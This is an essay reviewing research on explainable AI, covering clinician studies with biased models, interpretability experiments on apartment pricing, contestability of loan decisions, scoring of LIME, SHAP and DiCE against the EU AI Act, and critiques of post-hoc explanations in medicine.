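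With a standard model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline. When the researchers showed them systematically biased predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The 4.4-point gain is for predictions and explanations together, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed. The more important result is that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model, since that is when a hospital most needs a doctor to overrule the machine. Participants read case descriptions rather than treating patients, whom they could have examined further. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for some clinical software, that a doctor's review of a model's reasons can be the main safeguard.

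The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers hope their findings will lead to more education for clinicians about AI and bias. Education might help, because clinicians can't use an explanation to spot a bad reason unless they know what one looks like.

Other medical experiments have found small benefits or tested easier conditions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% accurate with its predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both the predictions and heat maps explaining them. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

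In one experiment, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. But the participants were not medical experts, and their ratings do not show whether a doctor would make better diagnoses.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a clear benefit, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In that design, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that is persuasive but false. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers also have to include wrong advice and count how often people reject it.

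### Apartment prices and a formula in plain view

The largest experiments on this question asked lay people to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

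The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom got no help from a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The two-feature formula was easier to understand, in the sense that people who saw it were much better at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups with a model. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

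Understanding the two-feature formula did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box, and their adjusted predictions were less accurate than the model's own.

The researchers also included two unusual apartments. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the price less than those who saw a black box. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and appeared again, at about 0.3, in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American median.

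The last two experiments suggest why seeing the formula put people at a disadvantage. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. The researchers think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they failed to notice the odd number of bathrooms.

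A bank could use both ideas at little cost by asking loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and by flagging applications unlike those in the training data. Researchers would need to test separately whether this works as well with professionals and real loans, since the participants here were online workers who earned at most $2.50 in the first three experiments.

These results also complicate the case for interpretable models. People saw the model's exact formula, and it still did not help them catch errors. But they were judging one apartment at a time, while a doctor who reviews all 56 terms of the pneumonia model before a hospital adopts it has a different task and far more time. The experiments are better evidence about how to design a screen for daily use than about whether experts should be able to inspect a model.

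### Recourse and contestability

For a person scored by a model, a better decision may mean a different one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways of getting a different decision. Recourse means telling people how to change their circumstances so that the next decision is favourable, on the assumption that this one was right. Contestability means looking for evidence to overturn a decision that may be wrong. The refused applicant is using recourse if they pay down a card until utilisation is 60%. If they instead prove that the missed payment belongs to someone else, they have contested the decision and should get the loan without paying down anything.

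Freiesleben and colleagues judge whether a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards, and they define two kinds of error. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the true probability of default for someone with the applicant's true features is within the lender's limit. If that probability is 28% and the limit is 20%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if the applicant is among the 72% who would have repaid.

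Many writers hope that explanations will let people contest decisions by exposing something absurd in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods don't show that the decision about a person was wrong, even when that person is right about what is absurd. For example, a lender refuses an applicant with 61% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 40,000 because its loan formula gives a risk of 20.2%. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would have been approved at 60% utilisation. The applicant may reply that two people this similar should get the same decision. If that is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the person with 60%.

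LIME has a similar limitation. Suppose its local formula implies that asking for a bigger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which seems backwards. If it is, and the formula fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. The estimate for the applicant may still be right, or not wrong enough to change the decision. Since most models are wrong somewhere, finding such an error is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong.

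People's intuitions can also be mistaken. A lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old. A very high income may come from irregular work, so more income does not always mean less risk.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects more broadly that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model again, because that is a fact about the model. However, such a counterfactual can be true and still give no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

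Explanations can still help people contest decisions by revealing which facts the lender used.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a lender's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that a feature value is wrong. If the refused applicant proves that the missed payment is not theirs, the formula gives 14.2%, and a lender that trusts its formula has to accept the result. People therefore need to know what data the lender used about them. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let them run the model on alternative inputs, but only a limited number, to make it harder for competitors to copy the model.

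Another kind is evidence the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and notes, and a borrower might produce a relative's promise to guarantee the loan. Considering more evidence should improve decisions on average. But the model has no input for a guarantee, so the borrower has to persuade a loan officer, and the outcome depends on negotiation.

The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models make conflicting predictions about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that are about equally accurate, varying only reasonable or arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve, at least 40 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the lender's way of choosing a model has at least a 40% chance of producing a wrong decision in this case.

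This shows that the decision was partly arbitrary, but not that it was mistaken, since most of the models support the refusal. Such a close split seems a good reason for a loan officer to review the application, but not for automatic approval. A lender could also hide the disagreement by training models that are nearly the same. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the models at random from those that are plausible and accurate, without considering the applicant's data.

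They argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view fits the submission of new facts well. The Court of Justice has suggested telling people how different data would have changed their result, which gives some support for letting them query the model. A right to learn what results 100 unused models would have given would be a much larger step.

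Their argument is strongest when the lender wants to follow its own standards and will reverse a refusal when given good evidence. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate in those cases. They also set aside ethical challenges. An applicant who thinks it unfair to consider postcodes at all would need to contest the lender's standards, not just its accuracy.

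### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act need to know which explanation methods to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to answer this by scoring ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then weighting the properties by what each article of the Act appears to require. The table gives their scores for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

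| Property | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influenced the output | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves out only irrelevant features | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives similar cases similar explanations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives a fine level of detail | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed every one after reviewing the research. They say the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and warn that a high total does not prove legal compliance.

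Some of the scores look generous. SHAP gets 4 for resisting manipulation, but Slack and colleagues' discriminatory classifiers usually misled it too, though less completely than they misled LIME. It also gets 5 for including only features that influenced the output, yet one version of SHAP attributed a model's output to the warning marker, which the model ignored.

DiCE's stability score of 1 may be less of a problem than it appears. If one applicant's suggestion from DiCE is to pay down a credit card and a nearly identical applicant's is to earn more, both suggestions can be correct.

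A bigger limitation is that none of the seven properties concerns what people can do with an explanation. Article 86 entitles affected people to clear and meaningful explanations, and Sovrano and colleagues say these should help people exercise rights such as contesting a decision. A company could choose the method with the highest score and still send borrowers explanations they couldn't use to find an error.

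### The "false hope" argument

Some researchers conclude that medicine should stop asking for explanations of black boxes. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods fail in ways that can cause problems when doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both where developers built the model and elsewhere, as a more direct way than explanation to make health workers trust AI and to make its decisions transparent. They also caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

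*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, makes a similar case against requiring post-hoc explanations. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the paper calls what doctors gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because they feel that they understand the black box better when they don't. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

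Later evidence mostly supports these warnings. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability and limited fidelity among the main weaknesses of explanation methods. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) defends the goal of explanation but agrees that existing approaches are somewhat unsatisfactory. It argues that doctors could evaluate an output better if they could work out which factors were crucial to it. This is plausible, but the explanation must identify those factors correctly, and doctors usually cannot check whether it does.

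Explanations that are too unreliable to guide patient care can still help developers find faults, which is the best reply to the "false hope" argument. The researchers who studied the COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, for example, could test what their attribution maps suggested by swapping text markers between images, so they did not have to trust the maps. If a map had been wrong, they would have lost some time, while a doctor who acts on a wrong explanation may harm a patient.

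Even developers do not always use explanations well. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others which found that data scientists understood the available tools poorly and could not use them effectively to debug models. Explanations are most likely to help developers who know what an explanation method measures and test each suspicion with an experiment.

Validation has its own blind spots, since testing the pneumonia networks on more hospital records would probably not have exposed the asthma problem.

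Ghassemi and colleagues wrote about clinical models. Their advice is harder to apply to lending, because a lender must give each rejected applicant reasons, and validating the model cannot provide them.
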